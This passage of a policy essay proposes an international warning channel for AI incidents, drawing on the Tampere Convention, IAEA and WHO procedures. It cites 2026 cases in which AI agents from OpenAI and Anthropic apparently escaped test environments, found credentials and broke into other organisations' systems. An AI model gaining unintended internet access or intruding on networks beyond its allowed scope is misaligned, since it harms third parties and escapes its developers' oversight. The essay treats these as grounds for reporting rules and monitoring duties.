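The channels that governments use most have someone on duty who knows what to do with a message. As late as 2022, the Tampere coordinator had legal duties but no procedure for activating the treaty. So it makes sense for governments to start a channel for AI incidents by choosing the office that will answer at night and the engineers it will call. They could do that within weeks, while a treaty may take years.

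They could build on the computer emergency response teams that many countries already have, which warn local organisations about attacks. On 31 July 2026, Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, which told Thai readers that the incident had affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported. ThaiCERT was relaying a public statement, ten days after the original announcement. With a direct contact at OpenAI or in the American government, it might have been able to warn Thai organisations sooner.

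The history of the nuclear channel is a reason for doubt. Its law came almost two decades before the IAEA's present emergency centre and gave officials a reason to share bad news. A duty officer for AI incidents without legal authority might answer the telephone promptly but then have to wait two days for permission to say anything. Each government could also solve this without a treaty by giving its officers written permission to share certain facts, such as which systems are under attack.

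### Bringing in the leading AI states

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so a treaty that the United States had not joined would have imposed no duty on their home government in July. The Tampere Convention entered into force without several of the countries best able to send equipment, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out many of the most likely sources of an incident.

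But if an agreement needs both countries, each can veto its contents. They might accept only a text full of exceptions for national security, much as Tampere has exceptions for national law throughout. They could also agree on a good channel that only they can use. If an American AI agent then broke into a hospital network in Kenya, a message from Washington to Beijing would not help the hospital.

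The US–China channel is still a sensible start, because two governments can agree faster than fifty. It would be much more useful if both also promised to pass warnings to any country where they knew of a victim, which wouldn't require those countries to join anything.

### Deadlines, and when the clock starts

Because "promptly" in the Convention has no fixed limit, a slow government can claim that it complied. The 24-hour rule in the International Health Regulations is much firmer. The incidents of 2026 suggest, however, that a similar rule for AI would have gained less time than one might expect.

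OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so a 24-hour reporting deadline starting from that discovery would have changed almost nothing. Anthropic found its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday, so the same deadline would have saved about two days. The delays before discovery were much longer. At OpenAI, roughly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the discovery of what the agents had done. At Anthropic, about three months passed.

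A better trigger for reporting would be an agent's escape, meaning any unintended internet access during training or testing. Under that rule, OpenAI's reporting period would have begun in late May, when one of its teams saw this happen in a training run. A report might also have forced the company's leaders to find out what the team had seen.

An early trigger would produce many reports about trivial events. It would also give companies a reason not to review their records, since a company that doesn't review them won't discover anything to report. Anthropic found its incidents only because it chose to look. So a deadline probably needs to come with a duty to monitor training and tests, which a company's own regulator can enforce much more easily than a foreign government can.

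The length of the deadline matters too. OpenAI's agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had high-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters by 12 July. The European code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach, which may suit an investigator but is too long for a victim who could still shut an agent out.

### A route for companies

Under Tampere, only governments can ask for help. In July 2026, companies held nearly all the useful information and told the victims directly. If OpenAI had needed to go through the American government and then a foreign ministry, the message would probably have arrived later and with less technical detail.

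Victims would also benefit from a way to reach developers. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it was in effect asking whose agent was responsible. Nobody answered until four days later, when OpenAI's own alarm led the company to discover the connection. A channel that put the question to every major developer on 16 July might have produced an answer sooner, since Anthropic needed only about a day to find its three incidents among 141,006 test runs. An earlier answer would also have helped OpenAI, whose agents were attacking its own research systems from 13 to 19 July.

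Governments have good reasons to be wary of letting companies use the channel freely. The US government may not want an American company to describe an unpatched flaw to the Chinese government, and a company might send alarming messages about a competitor. The space charter's list of authorised users offers a workable compromise. An AI channel could register a few security staff at each large developer, let them contact victims and one another directly, and require them to send messages to foreign governments through their own government.

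### Money and practice

Much of OCHA's unfunded work under the Convention seems never to have been finished. An AI channel would need similar routine work, such as checking telephone numbers, maintaining a standard form for warnings and making sure that new employees at developers know the channel exists. If governments create these tasks, they should also decide who will pay for them.

A channel that carries a few serious messages a year may not need a permanent secretariat. Two governments can maintain a direct line with their existing staff, whereas they would argue over where to put a new international office, who should lead it and who may see its files. An AI desk that only relayed warnings could start with far fewer staff than the IAEA's emergency centre, which also runs exercises and sends missions.

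Holding exercises is the easiest of these lessons to apply. The IAEA holds them regularly, but there is no known equivalent for Tampere. Officials could replay the July timeline with invented names. A platform would report an intrusion by an unknown agent, and participants would have to find the developer, identify other victims and stop the agent. They would soon learn whether they had the phone numbers they needed.

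American and Chinese officials might refuse to rehearse this together, because a realistic exercise shows each side how quickly the other's experts can trace an attack and which systems they worry about. That concern is reasonable for large exercises, but it hardly applies to a monthly test message that the other side only has to acknowledge.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A warning about an AI incident is easier to deliver than a satellite terminal because it doesn't need an import permit, a radio licence or physical transport. Much of the Convention's text deals with obstacles that a channel for AI warnings would mostly avoid, so the Convention's weakness on customs is not much of an argument against such a channel.

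The participants' motives are a more serious difference. The government of a flooded country usually wants others to know that it needs help, and the state that lends it 40 terminals has little to hide. But a company whose agent has broken into someone else's systems may face fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A government may be protecting a military project, or may not want a rival to learn that it has lost control of a model. The Tampere procedure doesn't address this, because it begins when a government asks for help.

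Chernobyl is a closer comparison, since the Soviet government had strong reasons to keep quiet. But monitors abroad could detect the radiation, whereas an AI agent leaves less obvious evidence of where it came from. Hugging Face could see that an agent was attacking it but could not identify the developer. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed anything.

This is a good reason to let outsiders start the process, as WHO can when it asks a government about an unofficial report of an outbreak. But a government might then use the channel to blame a rival without good evidence, since an AI incident, unlike a flood, can lead to an accusation. Lim and Kok list mistrust among the obstacles to the US–China plan. An honest warning could look like an admission of fault, and a question about an attack like an attempt to find out what the other side knows.

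The companies were more open in 2026 than this might suggest. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. However, these are only the incidents that became known, and we can't infer from them how many incidents companies or governments have kept secret.

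Possible fines from the Commission could make the next company more careful with its tests, or slower to admit that one has gone wrong. Regulators could reduce the risk of delay by promising that if a company warns victims quickly, they won't use the warning as evidence against it. The promise would have to be narrow, so that they could still penalize the company for leaving a test environment open to the internet.
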